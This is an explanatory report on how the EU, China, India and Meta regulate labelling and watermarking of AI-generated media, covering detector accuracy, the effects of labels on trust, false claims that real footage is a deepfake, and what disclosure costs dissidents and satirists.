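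Suppose Clara, who lives in Lisbon, makes the same video that Meera made in Pune, in which a minister opens a bridge and it collapses. If she posts it on social media in a personal capacity, she doesn't have to label it. If she regularly earns money from her videos, she is a deployer and must label it. The company that provides her AI tool must add a hidden mark in both cases.

This exemption seems to have become clearer during drafting. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, called it "narrower than it reads" in a commentary on the May 2026 draft Guidelines. The final text expressly lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media as exempt.

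Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, so Article 50 doesn't make them liable if they fail to preserve marks or help people detect AI content, though the Commission "strongly" encourages them to do both. Deployers outside the EU are covered if they direct content at people in the EU or authorise its distribution there, which can include posting a deepfake on the open internet. A professional satirist in Delhi or Istanbul could therefore have a duty under EU law.

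The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. According to the covering document, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions are ready. By 5 November, the download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered them in every official EU language except Romanian. The page described the Guidelines as adopted but gave no date for formal adoption.

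Providers whose AI systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had an extension until 2 December to add hidden marks, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The timeline takes account of the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The extension did not apply to deployers' visible labels. Nobody has to go back and label content from before August.

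### Satire and published text

Article 50 requires satirical deepfakes to be labelled but allows a less intrusive label. When a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer need only disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. The notice can go beside the video, in the credits or, for a cinema film, where people buy tickets. It must still be clear and must reach viewers by the time they first see the deepfake.

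The Guidelines define satire as work meant to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. One example is a picture altered to show a real politician in a scene that mocks their decisions. The Guidelines therefore treat political ridicule as a legitimate use of a deepfake, which China's labelling rules never do.

The word "evidently" narrows the concession. The ordinary labelling rules apply if the audience may be unsure whether a work is satire, or if the work is partly informative. Clara's video has a better claim to the lighter label if the minister cuts the ribbon with absurdly large scissors than if it looks like the evening news. Deadpan satire benefits least because it works by briefly fooling people. Clara must decide before publishing whether her video qualifies, and a regulator may later disagree.

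Deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform people about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or policing. Even then, they can omit the label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling.

This exception could make it harder for some writers to stay anonymous. The Guidelines say that whoever holds editorial responsibility should publish their identity and contact details. Newspapers already do this, but a small group that runs a critical website under a pseudonym may prefer to add the AI label and keep its members' names private. The details can be those of an organisation or a job title, so the rule doesn't always expose an individual. People who write in a purely personal capacity have no labelling duty.

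### What the hidden mark contains

Article 50 requires a hidden mark but doesn't specify its contents. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), whose drafting was chaired by independent experts. The Commission's notice of 10 June, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), describes the Code as voluntary. Companies have a strong reason to sign it, because the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Those that don't sign must prove compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. The Commission's list of signatories has grown to 266, including 103 that signed the part for providers.

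Those providers generally commit to marking pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata that indicates whether AI generated or altered the content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no mark.

The earlier draft of the Code moved towards a fuller record of each file's origin, but the final version makes the names of the AI system and its provider, and the type of edit, optional. Under the Code, providers are also to keep privacy-sensitive information out of this fuller record. If it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, it should preferably go in a separate part of the metadata.

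The Guidelines address identity more directly, stating that the marking duty focuses on how content is made, "not on who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The EU also does not require anything like China's content number.

Unlike China's label, the EU's signed metadata includes the time, where the system knows it. This could sometimes help to identify someone. A service that makes 100,000 pictures a day produces on average about 1.2 a second, so a time accurate to the second would leave only one or two candidates. For a service that makes 100 million a day, more than 1,100 pictures would share the same second. In either case, an investigator would need the provider to have kept a record of which accounts were generating pictures at that time.

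The Code doesn't require such a record. Providers may keep copies or digital fingerprints of their output to recognise it later, but they must limit these to the output and give users control over what is stored and for how long. The Code says that it creates no general commitment to store prompts. A company may still hold account records for its own reasons, and Article 50 doesn't prevent the police from using other laws to request them.

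### Anthropic's text watermark

The EU's text rules attracted wide attention in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark its Claude chatbot's writing worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the change, and two days later Anthropic responded to users' concerns in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

Like OpenAI's text watermark, Anthropic's uses a secret key to influence the choice of words. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the choice depends on the key and the few preceding words instead of a random number. Someone with the key can later check whether the words match the choices the key would produce.

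One match is weak evidence of the watermark, because people also use words like "grey". Suppose, as a simplification, that every choice is between two equally good words, so that human writing matches the key half the time, and that 70% of the choices in an edited passage match. If the passage contains ten such choices, human writing would match at least that well about 17% of the time. With 100 choices, it would do so in about one in 25,000 passages. This is why the watermark works poorly on short texts and why a complete rewrite removes it.

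The result shows only how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. Anthropic says the watermark contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation, and that nobody can recover those details from the watermark or its key. This follows from the design Anthropic describes, in which the mark depends only on the key and the text. A company could identify customers by giving each one a separate key, but the Commission's guidance on creator information weighs against doing that for Article 50 marking.

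The watermark could still help an investigation indirectly, because the police could use it to identify which company to ask. They would then need legal authority to demand records, and Anthropic would need to have kept the conversation.

Critics had a stronger case about user choice. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* that readers see no label, users cannot turn the watermark off, and Anthropic disclosed it by updating a help page. Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. An EU rule therefore affects writers in countries whose governments never adopted it and whose courts may offer them less protection.

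Another objection is that the watermark can make human writing look AI-generated. Axios reported that text might trigger the detector even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic's later explanation makes this seem unlikely for light proofreading, because nearly all the words are still the writer's own. It seems more likely for translation, because Claude chooses every word.

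The Commission's Guidelines list AI translation as an example of editing that does not need a mark. Anthropic marks translations anyway, which seems to go further than the law requires. If a witness to police violence writes an account in Burmese and uses Claude to translate it into English, the English version will contain the watermark. An official could then dismiss the account as AI-generated, even though the witness wrote all of the original. Anthropic warns that the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, but a hostile official has no reason to mention this.

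Anthropic has also responded to the concern that watermarking makes Claude's writing worse. It cites a test in which Google DeepMind, which developed the method, gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot. These users' ratings did not differ significantly from those of other users. This is good evidence that readers don't notice the watermark, but it isn't relevant to the concerns about choice and misuse.

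By early December, Anthropic had added watermarks to older models as well, according to its page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On some of these models, changing the randomness settings can make the watermark unreliable. Anyone can check a file's metadata with a free tool, but the text detector is open only to selected organisations, including regulators, police forces, news media and researchers. The page doesn't specify whether these organisations include police forces outside the EU.

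### Advantages for the police

The Code allows this restricted access because text detectors are less reliable than image detectors, and the public might misread the results. The restriction is meant to be temporary, but while it lasts, the police can run a check that an ordinary writer cannot. A person accused of publishing AI-written text may be unable to test the claim directly, though a journalist or researcher with access could do it for them.

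Signatories must also give the police, regulators, journalists and researchers free and unlimited use of their detectors. The detectors reveal where content came from but not who made it. To protect people who submit content for checking, the Code normally requires the provider to delete the content as soon as the check is finished and prohibits the provider from using it for other purposes.

The second advantage is an exception to the labelling duties. If the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, the police don't have to label the deepfakes or text they produce, and the AI system's provider doesn't have to add a hidden mark. The European Commission's examples are a video of events that never happened and an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review.

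The exception has reasonable uses. An undercover officer investigating child abuse, for example, could not use a fake picture labelled as fake. Leaving the warning on social media unlabelled is harder to justify, since it is meant for the public, who have the same interest in knowing that a machine wrote it. The exception also means that a missing mark is weakest as evidence of authenticity when the state made the content. Article 50 requires a legal basis for each such use, so what the police may leave unmarked depends heavily on other EU and national laws.

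### Missing labels and disputes

If Clara is a professional and leaves off the label, she breaks the law and may be fined. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, though authorities can consider a small company's size. Even a remote chance of a large fine could make a freelance satirist cautious.

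Her video can still stay online unless it breaks another law or the platform's rules. When signatories to the Code learn of a missing or incorrect label, they must review well-supported reports and correct the problem without undue delay, so the usual remedy is a new label rather than deletion.

The Guidelines also try to keep AI labels from influencing whether a platform treats a post as illegal. The platform should decide that only under the law the post may have broken. A correct label does not protect a defamatory video, and the same is true in India. The label also should not make a post seem suspicious and therefore more likely to be removed.

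The link between labels and control of content is closer under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and "civic discourse", including risks from disinformation that may be legal. The Commission expects hidden marks to help platforms find AI-generated disinformation. The law suggests putting a prominent notice on realistic fakes, whether or not the maker used AI. A platform could also respond by showing political deepfakes to fewer people. "Civic discourse" is a broad term, and Article 50 makes the relevant posts easier for software to find.

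National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Both mainly check whether companies comply. Article 50 doesn't create a special tribunal for someone who thinks a platform has wrongly labelled a genuine video as AI-generated.

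### Meta's rule on unlabelled AI content

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that people who post realistic AI-generated pictures, video or audio on Instagram and Facebook must label them. If Meta detects an unlabelled post, it will leave the post up but limit its reach, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. The rule doesn't apply to obviously unreal content or to pictures with minimal edits.

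Meta tells the user about the restriction, and the user can then regain eligibility for recommendations by admitting they used AI, or ask for a review if Meta has made a mistake. This is more than India's rules guarantee to someone whose video disappears after an official order. But Meta wrote the rule and also handles detection and review, so a user who disagrees with the outcome may have no independent body to appeal to within this process.

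Meta can act against a particular post without a government order, and the rule doesn't require it to remove anything. This is a major difference from China's removal campaigns. But the two systems partly overlap, since the EU's platform law encourages labels of this kind and, in China, Rednote also limits the distribution of unlabelled AI content under its own rules.

The rule also applies to people whom Article 50 does not cover. Clara has no legal duty to label a video she makes for fun, but on Instagram she must label it or lose much of her audience. That can be a serious penalty for political satire, which has little effect if few people see it. She can reverse the penalty by adding a label, which is a much smaller burden than losing her account or answering to the police.

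The rule's practical effect will depend on detection. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce it effectively, since its platforms are full of realistic AI videos that it has failed to deal with. Uneven detection would be unfair to people whose tools mark their output, because Meta can find their posts more easily than posts from people who remove the marks.

### Similar rules and the question of copying

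The table compares the three legal systems, with Meta's rule added as an example of a private one.

| Rules | Who must label? | What does the hidden mark contain? | Does a missing label lead to removal? | Who can learn the author's identity? | Who hears disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI providers, platforms and users | The provider's name or code and a number for each item, plus the platform's details | Often in practice, though the 2025 Measures do not order it | Authorities that can obtain the provider's log and verified account details | Providers must accept complaints, but the 2025 Measures set no procedure for contesting a label |
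| India | Companies whose tools make realistic audio or visual content, and large platforms; users must declare it | An identifier for the computer resource, where technically feasible | It can, because a platform that knowingly allows a breach risks its safe harbour | A complainant or an authority, where the law allows | The platform's complaints procedure, then the courts |
| European Union | AI providers and professional users | A sign that AI was involved, with a signature and time in metadata under the Code | Article 50 does not require removal, but fines are possible | Article 50 gives nobody this power, but other laws may | Companies review reports under the Code; national authorities enforce the law |
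| Meta | Users who post realistic AI content | The rule does not create one | No, but the post reaches fewer people | The rule gives nobody this power | Meta |

All three legal systems combine notices for people with hidden marks for software, and discourage the removal of those marks. China was the first to require labels, from January 2020, more than four years before the AI Act came into force. Other governments may therefore have borrowed from China, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did.

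Much of the similarity between countries' labelling mandates arises because any government that wants labels has to deal with the same companies and technical limits. The tools often come from industry. Anthropic, for example, uses C2PA metadata and a watermarking method from Google DeepMind to comply with EU law.

The evidence suggests that the EU did not copy China on the matters most relevant to state control. China's rules include a content number for every item, duties for platforms and ordinary users, and a connection to verified accounts. Article 50 has none of these. The Code refers to EU laws and open technical standards, and it doesn't cite a Chinese rule.

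India's rules are closer to China's. In both countries, users declare AI content when they upload it, platforms check for signs of AI, and the law forbids removing the hidden mark in at least some circumstances. The declaration is weak evidence that India borrowed from China, because Meta also asks its users for one. Stronger evidence would be a drafting paper or official statement that names the Chinese rules as a model, or unusual wording shared by both texts. The table shows that the two texts differ on the hidden mark, where shared wording would be most revealing.

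## Who decides what is synthetic, and what happens when they are wrong

When a file has lost its marks and the user declares nothing, the platform has to judge whether AI made it. China's "suspected" category, India's duty to check users' declarations and Meta's new rule all depend on this judgement. Viewers may believe a fake that the platform misses. Wrongly flagging a genuine recording casts doubt on evidence, possibly of something a government would like to deny.

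### How platforms judge unmarked content

Platforms rely on human reviewers and on classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell AI-made content from human work. A classifier gives each file a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it adds a label. A lower threshold catches more AI-made content but also mislabels more human work.

Platforms disclose little about these systems. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that X names no detection method, while YouTube mentions an internal system, introduced in May 2026, without explaining it. YouTube lets creators remove labels that this system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Creators can therefore remove a label wrongly added to a genuine video, but so can anyone whose unmarked fake was labelled correctly.

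The same researchers had experts examine 500 posts from the four platforms. The experts identified 43 deepfakes among posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and the platforms had labelled only 14 of them. The experts also had trouble with some posts, judging five to be genuine or unclear that carried a platform's AI label. Either the platform had information the experts lacked or it had made a mistake.

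OCPL describes Chinese platforms both missing AI-generated media and flagging human work. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February 2026, after the CAC had begun pressing platforms to act. Users of Rednote and Weibo complain that the platforms flag posts they wrote themselves, often because the posts follow a popular template. Digital artists find "may contain AI" notices on their own drawings, and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. These complaints don't show how often Chinese platforms make such mistakes.

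Rednote says it has a large team of human reviewers, but it receives more than 9 million posts a day. OCPL notes that no binding Chinese standard specifies how accurate a platform's detection must be. A platform can therefore flag a great deal of human work as AI-generated without breaking any rule on accuracy.

### How accurate detectors are

Detectors do much worse on material that circulates online than on the collections researchers have traditionally used to test them. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that made false claims about public events look credible, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten specialised detectors scored lower on this set than their average across eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. Checking a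 picture with several detectors is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because they tend to miss the same fakes.

Video detectors have trouble with videos from newer AI models. *DF26* (2026) measures how reliably a detector rates a fake video as more likely to be fake than a genuine one, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. Two leading detectors scored 94.3 and 92.3 on an older benchmark but 49.8 and 63.1 on videos from newer models.

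The measured accuracy of commercial detection tools depends heavily on the test. Hive's detector classified 98% of 630 artworks correctly, according to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026). In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which used real political deepfakes, Hive's accuracy was 83.62% in one part of the test and 44.51% in another. The best tool, Reality Defender, reached 93.51%. No commercial system reached 90% in an earlier test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). A platform or official who quotes a single accuracy figure may be describing a much easier task than judging protest footage.

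Detectors have particular trouble with partly edited pictures, which matter in politics because adding one weapon to a photograph can change its meaning. OCPL reports that commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% on partial edits. The lower figure matches a small test in *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), in which the detector Hive caught 55 of 100 edited images. That figure may not apply to other detectors or kinds of edit. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) found that detectors did well when AI had altered more than half of a picture and worse when it had altered less than a fifth.

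*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) offers one explanation for detectors' mistakes. AI editing tools often leave faint traces across the whole picture, even when the user changes only a small part, and many detectors learn to look for those traces. The researchers trained detectors on ordinary AI edits, then tested them on edits without these traces. The best detector was right only 60.3% of the time. A detector that relies on such traces might also flag a genuine photograph because somebody had used AI to sharpen it.

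Most of these studies focus on missed fakes. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false information, tested for false alarms in spring 2026 by giving five detectors 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. The detectors wrongly labelled the photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts (13%), and one of them, ScamAI, was wrong about six of the 15. The sample is small, but governments have reason to dispute pictures of this kind.

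Searching for a known watermark produces far fewer false alarms, but it helps only with files that still carry the mark. Google evaluated a version of its SynthID detector with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%.

People wrongly accused of faking media need more from a detection tool than accuracy. The human rights group WITNESS proposes a broader test for these tools, the TRIED Benchmark. According to its *Overview of TRIED*, current tools often don't explain their results well enough, and they often fall short on fairness, accessibility and fit with the local context. Someone who filmed a police beating can't do much to rebut a score of "87% likely AI", but they could respond if the tool showed which part of the picture led to that score. The New York Times tested detectors for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* and concluded that they can help to confirm a suspicion,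 but that other evidence should support any verdict.

### Why many flags would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many items when most of what it checks is genuine. By OCPL's estimate, 130 million videos are uploaded in China each day. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10% of them are synthetic, and that software detects 91% of those but also flags 5% of genuine videos. These three rates are assumptions, not measurements of any platform.

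The software would catch 11.83 million of the 13 million synthetic videos. It would also flag 5.85 million of the 117 million genuine ones, so about a third of its 17.68 million flags would be wrong. If only 1% of the videos were synthetic, roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong, because it would catch far fewer synthetic videos and wrongly flag slightly more genuine ones.

| Share of videos that are synthetic | Synthetic videos flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Synthetic videos missed |
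|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.83 million | 5.85 million | 33.1% | 1.17 million |
| 1% | 1.18 million | 6.44 million | 84.5% | 0.12 million |

Better marking by AI companies would not solve this problem and could make the remaining flags less trustworthy. If 10% of videos are synthetic and platforms can identify nine tenths of those from their marks, the classifier has only 1.3 million synthetic videos left to find among the same 117 million genuine ones. About 83% of its flags would then be wrong.

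The most effective remedy is to reduce false alarms. If the software flagged only 0.1% of genuine videos and still caught 91% of fakes, about 10% of its flags would be wrong even with only 1% of videos synthetic. But a platform that raises its threshold to reach that rate will miss more fakes. Human review is expensive at this scale. If checking a flag took one minute, the 17.68 million flags in the first case would take almost 37,000 people working eight hours a day.

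Errors on this scale would also make deliberate abuse hard to prove. If a platform wrongly labelled millions of genuine videos every day, a wrong label on footage of a protest would look like one more mistake. Officials who never ordered that label could still leave it in place while the platform corrected others.

### What a label does to true content

How much a wrong label matters depends on how viewers respond to it. In a 2024 study of news headlines, Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered trust even in headlines that were true or written by people, because participants assumed AI had produced the whole text. Labels also made participants less willing to share the headlines.

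Later experiments have found similar but small effects on belief. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, a note at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also reduced interest in the policy but did not significantly change support for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a US experiment with 1,601 people in which policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled.

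The most informative experiment on images is by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third group saw labels that were wrong or missing on one in three posts.

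The labels helped participants slightly in rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

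Participants continued to rely on the labels even when a third of the labels were wrong. Many suspected errors, but their suspicions were not very accurate. In the group with perfect labels, 48.9% thought they had seen human-made images labelled as AI-generated. A government that controlled labels could therefore influence some viewers even if the public knew the system made mistakes.

The evidence on sharing is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a text experiment and a study of label designs that found no effect on sharing intentions or engagement, while Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement with labelled posts declined.

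These average effects are too small to suggest that a label alone can discredit a true story. Footage used as evidence may be more vulnerable, because a video of a police shooting is evidence only if somebody actually recorded it, whereas an argument for basic income is equally good or bad whoever wrote it.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

A politician can dispute genuine footage without any label, by calling it a deepfake. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes experiments in which American participants learned of a politician's scandal and then read the politician's response. Among participants who read about the scandal in text, 44% opposed supporting the politician, but opposition fell to between 32% and 34% among those who then saw a false claim of misinformation. The false claim made no significant difference when participants had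 seen a video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 7 after the false claim, but about 3 after the apology. The false claim also strengthened their belief that the video had been manipulated, by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

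Comparing the lie with an apology probably overstates the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms the offence and the study didn't include a group that read a neutral response or none at all. Participants' greater belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Most participants were students, and few probably knew the politicians. The study shows that people may doubt a genuine video when the person in it tells them to, but the size of the political benefit is much less certain.

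In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of a conversation with political allies. Investigators found the recording to be authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it. Many pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not imitate, an argument that becomes weaker as AI improves. Others simply had a low opinion of Ardol. People who post replies are not a representative sample, but the case suggests that falsely blaming AI is of little help to someone the audience already distrusts.

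### Genuine evidence that authorities call synthetic

Ardol was a politician defending himself, not a public body ruling on evidence. A false claim from a head of state carries more authority. A video showed somebody throwing black bags out of an upper window of the White House. A White House spokesperson said a contractor had been doing maintenance, and the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign of AI manipulation, according to Black Dot Research's *Is this video of black bags being thrown out*. President Trump nevertheless blamed AI, Crouse reports in *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real*. Little was at stake, and Trump's own staff had already contradicted the claim. Where officials all give the same account and control the press, viewers may never hear such a claim contradicted.

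Tanzania is a more serious and less clear-cut case. Security forces killed protesters after the October 2025 election, and the government shut down the internet. A commission the president appointed reported in April 2026 that at least 518 people had died. Its chair, Mohamed Chande Othman, said that some widely shared images were authentic and that others "had been manipulated, using AI", according to TRT Afrika's *Tanzania's post-election unrest left at least 518 dead*.

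Othman's statement was at least partly right. Africa Check had found signs of AI in a viral video of police officers supposedly protesting against the president. But the Centre for Information Resilience, an independent group, analysed 185 images and videos and verified large piles of bodies and repeated live fire by security forces, according to The Standard's *Execution style killings in Tanzania election crackdown*. It also identified possible mass graves from satellite images, while the commission said that nobody had substantiated reports of mass graves. The president went further than the commission and accused the media, especially foreign outlets, of spreading significant misinformation, DW's *Tanzania's opposition criticizes 'whitewashing' of violence* (2026) reports. When officials say only that some images are fake, the government's supporters can doubt whichever ones they like.

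Chinese police have acted against a private individual in Yangzhou who said that AI had generated a company's official video of a car drifting, and that a self-driving vehicle had hit a sanitation worker. Police said he had made up both claims. They published the case in August 2026 as one of 14 involving rumours about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, but Xinhua does not specify the Yangzhou man's punishment.

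The company had a fair complaint if its video was genuine, and the invented accident could have harmed it even without the claim about AI. But the case also shows that the police will treat an accusation of AI use as a rumour. Someone who doubts an official video of a calm street after a riot may hesitate to say so if a wrong guess could bring a penalty. The police are unlikely to pursue an official who wrongly calls a citizen's video synthetic.

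None of these cases involved a compulsory AI label. Ardol, Trump and Othman made spoken or written claims, which anyone could quote and contest. A label would attract less attention. In China, a platform that suspects a video is AI-generated also records that suspicion in the file's metadata, so a genuine video could still be marked as suspect on the next platform. Whether its maker could get the label removed would depend on rights of appeal.

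State authorities can also make the opposite mistake of treating synthetic media as authentic. Mohamed reports that Sudan's national television promoted a recording of the leader of the paramilitary force fighting the army as if it were real, although people had already identified it as AI-generated.

### Fabricated protests

Fake protest videos are a problem for protesters as well as governments. After the Chinese actor Yu Menglong died in September 2025, many fans questioned the police's explanation that he fell accidentally. AI-generated videos of huge anti-government rallies over his death then spread on TikTok, drawing hundreds of thousands of views and comments, according to Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent*. They came from an account called "Team Taiwan Value". Many viewers believed the videos and expressed solidarity, but there is no evidence that any large rally took place.

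AI-generated videos of dissent give officials an honest reason to call such footage fake, and they make it easier to dismiss footage of a real demonstration later. *Behind Deepfakes* (Liu, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, shows how this argument can extend to other criticism of the state. One of its examples is a video of Chinese authorities demolishing a Tibetan temple, which the news agency AFP had found to be entirely AI-generated. Liu warns of the "liar's dividend", but also treats the idea that China oppresses Tibet as a bias in foreign chatbots. The fake temple video does not show that critical reporting on Tibet is false.

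NewsGuard identified seven AI-generated videos of Iran's January 2026 protests, from both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views in total, according to *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026). One showed women smashing a vehicle belonging to the Basij, a pro-government militia. An information blackout made the real protests hard to verify, and recycled footage added to the confusion, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

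Reliable labels could help protesters here by distinguishing fabricated videos from real recordings, but the labels have to be clear. The videos about Yu already carried the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and many people still believed them, perhaps because they did not notice the mark or know what it meant. A notice in plain words might have worked better.

The label also has to apply to a particular video. NewsGuard named seven fakes, which left other footage from Iran to be judged on its own evidence. Othman's remark about "some" and "others" instead cast doubt on every image from Tanzania.

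## What compulsory disclosure costs dissidents and satirists

Some people use synthetic media because a real recording would endanger them or would be impossible to make. An altered face lets a witness speak on camera without being identified by the police, and a cloned voice lets a prisoner address a rally. Satirists use the same tools to make a politician appear to say absurd things. Many of these people already tell their audience that they used AI, so a legal duty to disclose it may add little burden. The burden is greater if the law dictates an intrusive label or requires a traceable number in the file.

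### Four makers who disclosed their use of AI

David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows activists who help gay and lesbian Chechens escape police torture and their own families. France's team used AI to replace the faces of more than 20 people with those of volunteers. The replacement faces move with the speakers' own, so the audience can still see fear or relief, which blurring would hide. The film opens with a notice that it disguises people who are fleeing for their lives. One of them, Maxim Lapunov, chose to go public, and the film shows his false face dissolving into his real one.

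After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, the authorities arrested journalists as well as protesters. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, responded with a news programme in which two AI presenters, El Pana and La Chama, read reports from Venezuelan newsrooms. The reporters did not have to show their faces or give their names. The presenters told viewers early on that they were not real.

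In December 2023, while Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, his party held an online rally and played a speech of about four minutes in a clone of his voice. The party said staff had expanded the speech from notes Khan sent through lawyers. A caption identified the voice as AI-generated and the speech as based on his notes, but listeners still had to trust the party that Khan had approved the words.

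The American satirist Christopher Kohls was in much less danger. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video the same day in a post that drew more than 100 million views. The Associated Press reported at the time that Musk did not mention that the video was a parody. A disclosure in a title can therefore be lost when someone else shares the video.

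### Three separate costs

A visible label can weaken a joke or make true testimony seem false, and a hidden identifier can expose the person who made the file. Fear of these effects, or of being penalised for a labelling mistake, can stop people from making the work at all.

The visible label did little harm in these four cases, because the makers wanted their audiences to know about the AI and chose how to tell them. Viewers of *Welcome to Chechnya* learn from its notice that the faces are false and why, which helps them trust the rest. A standard "AI-generated" badge would not distinguish the false faces from the rest of the film. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels can make people doubt true claims, so a witness whose words are real could lose credibility.

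People who are willing to disclose that they used AI may still not want a hidden identifier to reveal who they are. None of the four cases is known to have involved a content number like China's. The table shows what such a number could have revealed if the provider had kept records and given them to the authorities.

| Case | How the makers disclosed the AI | Whom a content number could have exposed |
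|---|---|---|
| *Welcome to Chechnya* | A notice at the start | The person who altered the faces, and possibly the witnesses |
| Venezuelan news programme | A statement by the presenters | The holder of the account that generated the presenters |
| Imran Khan's speech | A caption | The party worker who cloned the voice |
| Kohls's parody | The word "PARODY" in the title | Nobody new, because Kohls posted it openly |

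The danger is greatest for witnesses whose faces are disguised with AI. Someone who uses an online service to replace a face must first upload the undisguised footage. If the provider keeps that footage, an identifying number in the finished video could lead investigators to it, and the disguise would not protect the witness from anyone who could obtain the provider's files. Software that runs on the film-maker's own computer avoids this risk, as long as it does not write an identifying number into the file.

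The risk to the Venezuelan programme would depend on where the account holder lived. The Venezuelan police would learn little from a number that led to staff in Colombia, since Connectas ran the project openly. But if a reporter in Caracas had generated the video, the number could lead to an arrest, even though the presenters had said they were not real.

### What California required of parody

The Harris video led to the best-documented legal dispute over labels on satire. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement "should be illegal". On 17 September 2024 he signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 applied mainly to people who distributed deepfakes, and AB 2655 to large online platforms. Kohls sued the day he signed them.

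AB 2839 covered digitally created or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person. Among other things, it banned people from maliciously and knowingly distributing such media if it showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The ban began 120 days before an election. Any recipient could sue the distributor, even without having suffered harm.

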